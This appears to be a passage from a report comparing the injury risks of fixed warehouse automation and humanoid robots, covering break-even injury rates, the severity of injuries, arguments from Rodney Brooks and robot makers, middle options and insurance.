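| | Conveyor and fixed arm | Humanoid in a workcell | Humanoid without barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual work left | 1 full-time worker | 1 full-time worker | Half a full-time worker |
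| Injuries prevented per year | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.158 |
| Entries to clear jams and do repairs | 500 | 1,000 | Included in shared hours |
| Hours people spend within reach | 83 | 167 | 4,000 |
| Break-even rate | One injury in 620 hours | One in 1,230 hours | One in 25,400 hours |

The humanoid without barriers removes the most manual work, but it has to be about 41 times as safe as the fixed arm per hour that someone is within reach.

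Fixed robots can probably prevent far more injuries than they cause. At Sweden's 1977 rate of one accident a year per 40 robots, the fixed arm would add 0.025 injuries a year to the 0.045 from the remaining manual work. The total would be 0.07, which is 61% lower than the four people's current injury rate. If twice as many entries into the fenced area caused twice as many injuries, the total with the humanoid would be 0.095.

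No comparable figure exists for humanoids without barriers. Such a humanoid would have to injure someone at most once in about 84,000 shared hours to be as safe as the fixed arm, and not just as safe as the four people. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 250,000 shared hours without an injury. Digit's 65,000 hours don't count towards this total because they were in workcells.

The fixed arm loses its safety advantage if it can do only a small part of the job. Suppose the shelves move every few months, so that a conveyor could replace only one of the four workers. The other three would still suffer 0.135 injuries a year between them, and the arm would bring the total to 0.16. A humanoid in a movable workcell would be safer if it could still replace three workers, with a total of 0.095 injuries a year.

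The official rate is an average for everyone in the industry, including office staff, so people who lift totes all day probably get hurt more often. If their rate were twice the average, the open humanoid would break even at one injury in 12,700 hours. If a faster pace raised the remaining worker's injury rate by 41%, as the Amazon percentages imply, the conveyor and arm would prevent 0.117 injuries a year instead of 0.135.

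The calculation also leaves out what happens to the people the robot replaces. If three of them move to equally strenuous jobs elsewhere in the warehouse, they will still be injured at the same rate. The warehouse may move more totes per injury without any of its workers being safer.

### Giving more weight to serious injuries

The first table counts all injuries equally, whether a strained back or a crushed skull. Manual lifting mostly causes strains, whereas *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* found mainly amputations and fractures among severe robot accidents.

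One way to allow for this is to count an injury with days off work as ten and any other as one. These weights are a value judgement. The average warehouse injury then scores 3.8. If every robot injury leads to days off work, the robot can cause only 38% as many injuries as before. That assumption is probably too pessimistic, because most of the robot-related claims in Ohio were minor.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 32 deaths in American warehousing in 2024. The industry employs about 1.84 million people, so the rate is roughly 1.7 deaths per 100,000 workers a year.

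| What is counted | Conveyor and fixed arm | Humanoid in a workcell | Humanoid without barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All injuries equally | One in 620 hours | One in 1,230 hours | One in 25,400 hours |
| Injuries with days off work count ten times | One in 1,620 hours | One in 3,250 hours | One in 66,800 hours |
| Deaths only | One in 1.6 million hours | One in 3.2 million hours | One in 66 million hours |

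The limit in the last row is so strict because moving totes by hand rarely kills anyone. A humanoid could halve injuries in this job and still increase deaths. Demonstrating a rate as low as one death in 66 million shared hours would take nearly 200 million hours without a death, or five years of operation at 10,000 such sites. No trial could establish the rate in time, so the robot's maker would have to make fatal contact physically unlikely, for example by giving the robot a lighter body.

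The balance is different for work that already kills people. If four workers each face a yearly risk of death of one in 1,000, a robot that replaces all of them prevents one death every 250 years on average. If people work near the robot for 4,000 hours a year, it would break even if it caused one death per million of those hours. It would probably do better than this, because people have less reason to stand beside the robot when the job itself is dangerous.

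### The makers' case for generality

Humanoid makers argue that their robots can do strenuous jobs that fixed machines can't do economically. One such job is parts sequencing, the sorting that Atlas is practising for Hyundai. According to Boston Dynamics' *Getting Real with Humanoids*, this job is difficult for conventional automation because a complete solution must handle thousands of parts of different shapes and weights.

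Digit can also use the same hallways as people without a "million-dollar facility retrofit", according to Stacker's *Before AI robots enter your home, they're learning to work in warehouses*, which a technology company produced. Agility's Daniel Diez says Digit costs less than an employee in hard-to-staff jobs, but Ticong notes that customers have yet to test this.

Cost matters for safety because a conveyor can prevent injuries only if the employer can afford it. Speed matters less. Automated Warehouse's *Humanoids in warehouses* acknowledges that humanoids are slower than specialised machines but argues that they don't need to be as fast. A slow robot that takes over all the heavy lifting at one awkward spot may protect more people than a faster machine that the employer can't install there.

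Companies do not always start robots on the jobs where they would prevent the most harm. Hyundai plans to start its Atlas robots on parts sequencing in 2028 and component assembly by 2030. Work with heavy loads and repetitive motions will come later, according to Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028* (2026). The company expects this later work to make its factories safer, but until it begins, most of the promised safety benefit is a forecast.

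The robot makers' case that general-purpose robots are safer is strongest where the job is dangerous, fixed machines would leave most of the work to people, and the robot can work away from people. The case is weaker for moving totes across a flat floor, where a conveyor or a wheeled robot is often available.

### Brooks and the case for specialised machines

In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. He explains that these robots balance by putting large amounts of energy into their movements. If one falls anyway, its legs can swing fast and hit anyone nearby.

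Brooks argues that small humanoids give people a false sense of security. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions has eight times the mass, and he estimates that it needs at least eight times the energy. Its centre of mass also starts twice as high, so a fall releases 16 times as much energy. Real robots don't scale so simply, because makers save weight on the larger ones.

A humanoid that takes two seconds to crouch may need a distance of four metres, so three metres is not extreme. Brooks doubts that anyone will certify walking robots to share space with people until someone invents a safer way for them to walk. A commenter under the essay, apparently from Agility, pointed out that factories already accept workcells and called 24 months a conservative timeline for robots to leave them. Brooks was unconvinced, and said he had once stood far too close to a Digit when it fell and had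 not gone near a walking one since.

Rodney Brooks expects "humanoid" robots to acquire wheels, different numbers of arms and simpler grippers but still be called humanoid. He has a commercial interest in that prediction, since his company, Robust AI, makes mobile robots for warehouses and factories. He explains in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that anyone nearby can grab one of these robots and redirect it. This useful safety feature would be hard to copy on a robot that might fall when pulled.

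Other makers of specialised robots agree with him. Hamid Montazeri of Locus Robotics told Robotics & Automation News (2025) that humanoids are not yet capable or cheap enough to fill gaps in warehouse staffing, unlike wheeled robots with AI designed for that work. In Fortune's *Specialized robots not humanoid robots will dominate robotics*, the head of another robotics company makes a similar economic argument. Both men have a commercial interest in specialised robots, but wheels do have a safety advantage.

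Specialisation has a drawback that these companies mention less often. Locus's Origin robot carries goods through the warehouse, while people still take them off the shelves. The robot saves them walking, but those who remain may spend the whole shift reaching and lifting, which the Amazon study suggests can increase strains. A robot that did the reaching as well might avoid the problem. It would need arms, which can also go on a wheeled base.

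### Middle options

Hyundai says it will introduce Atlas through "process-by-process validation", according to Automotive Logistics' *Humanoid robots*. If a general-purpose robot does only approved tasks, engineers know much of what they would know about a fixed cell, such as the heaviest load, the tools and the route. They can then assess a robot that moves 5-kilogram totes down one aisle without allowing for the possibility that it might carry a 50-kilogram casting.

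The restriction works only if something other than the learned policy enforces it. A list of approved tasks keeps a supervisor from asking the robot to pick up the casting, but the robot could still pick it up by mistake. A load limit in the safety controller could prevent that, though neither measure keeps a two-legged robot from falling.

A learned policy improves safety more when it controls a fixed arm inside a fence. The employer gives up mobility but little safety, because the usual safeguards of a robot cell still work. If the policy cleared half the jams in the tote example without help, it would halve the 500 entries and prevent about 0.0125 injuries a year. Handling enough odd-shaped totes to halve the remaining manual work would raise the total to 0.0225 a year.

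A site could also separate people and robots by time. If the humanoid worked without barriers only on a night shift and people spent 400 hours a year near it instead of 4,000, its break-even rate would be one injury in 2,540 hours. Agility's target of more than 20 working hours a day would help only if many of those hours fell when the aisles were empty. The site would also need a way to stop the robot when a cleaner or security guard came in.

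AI can also do part of the work without controlling the robot's movement. Kachaka, a small wheeled robot that delivers post in a Tokyo office, uses AI to recognise obstacles and walkable floor, while fixed rules control how it moves, Stacker reports. Engineers can check those rules, although the robot may still act on wrong information about its surroundings. This approach suits deliveries better than picking up unfamiliar objects, which is hard to write rules for.

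### Insurers have little to go on

Insurance premiums don't yet provide independent evidence about which kind of robot is riskier. PYMNTS's *Insurers Face a New Risk From Autonomous Robots* reports that insurers lack the claims history to price autonomous robots. If insurers charged more for one kind because it caused more claims, that would be such evidence.

One insurance policy for robots covers injuries and damage from AI navigation or perception failures, as well as lost production when a software update takes a robot out of service. But PYMNTS found that neither of two new products covers everyone who might be liable, since one accident can lead to claims against the hardware maker, the software developer and the company using the robot.

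In China, several large insurers have offered robot cover since September 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Insurers Move Into Robot Liability Market*. (Re)in Asia's *Humanoid Robots* reports that the country's insurance body plans model clauses for humanoid policies. Insurers' willingness to accept the risk at some price is weak evidence that the risk is small.

Actuarial Post's *Insuring physical AI* warns that if hundreds of customers use the same AI model, one fault could lead to claims from many of them at once. Insurers normally rely on accidents at different factories being unrelated, so that premiums from many customers pay for the few who make claims.

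Agility is developing a certification scheme for insurers, and its co-founder Jonathan Hurst says insurers need an industry-wide standard to understand the risk. They will also need to know how long people spend near the robots.
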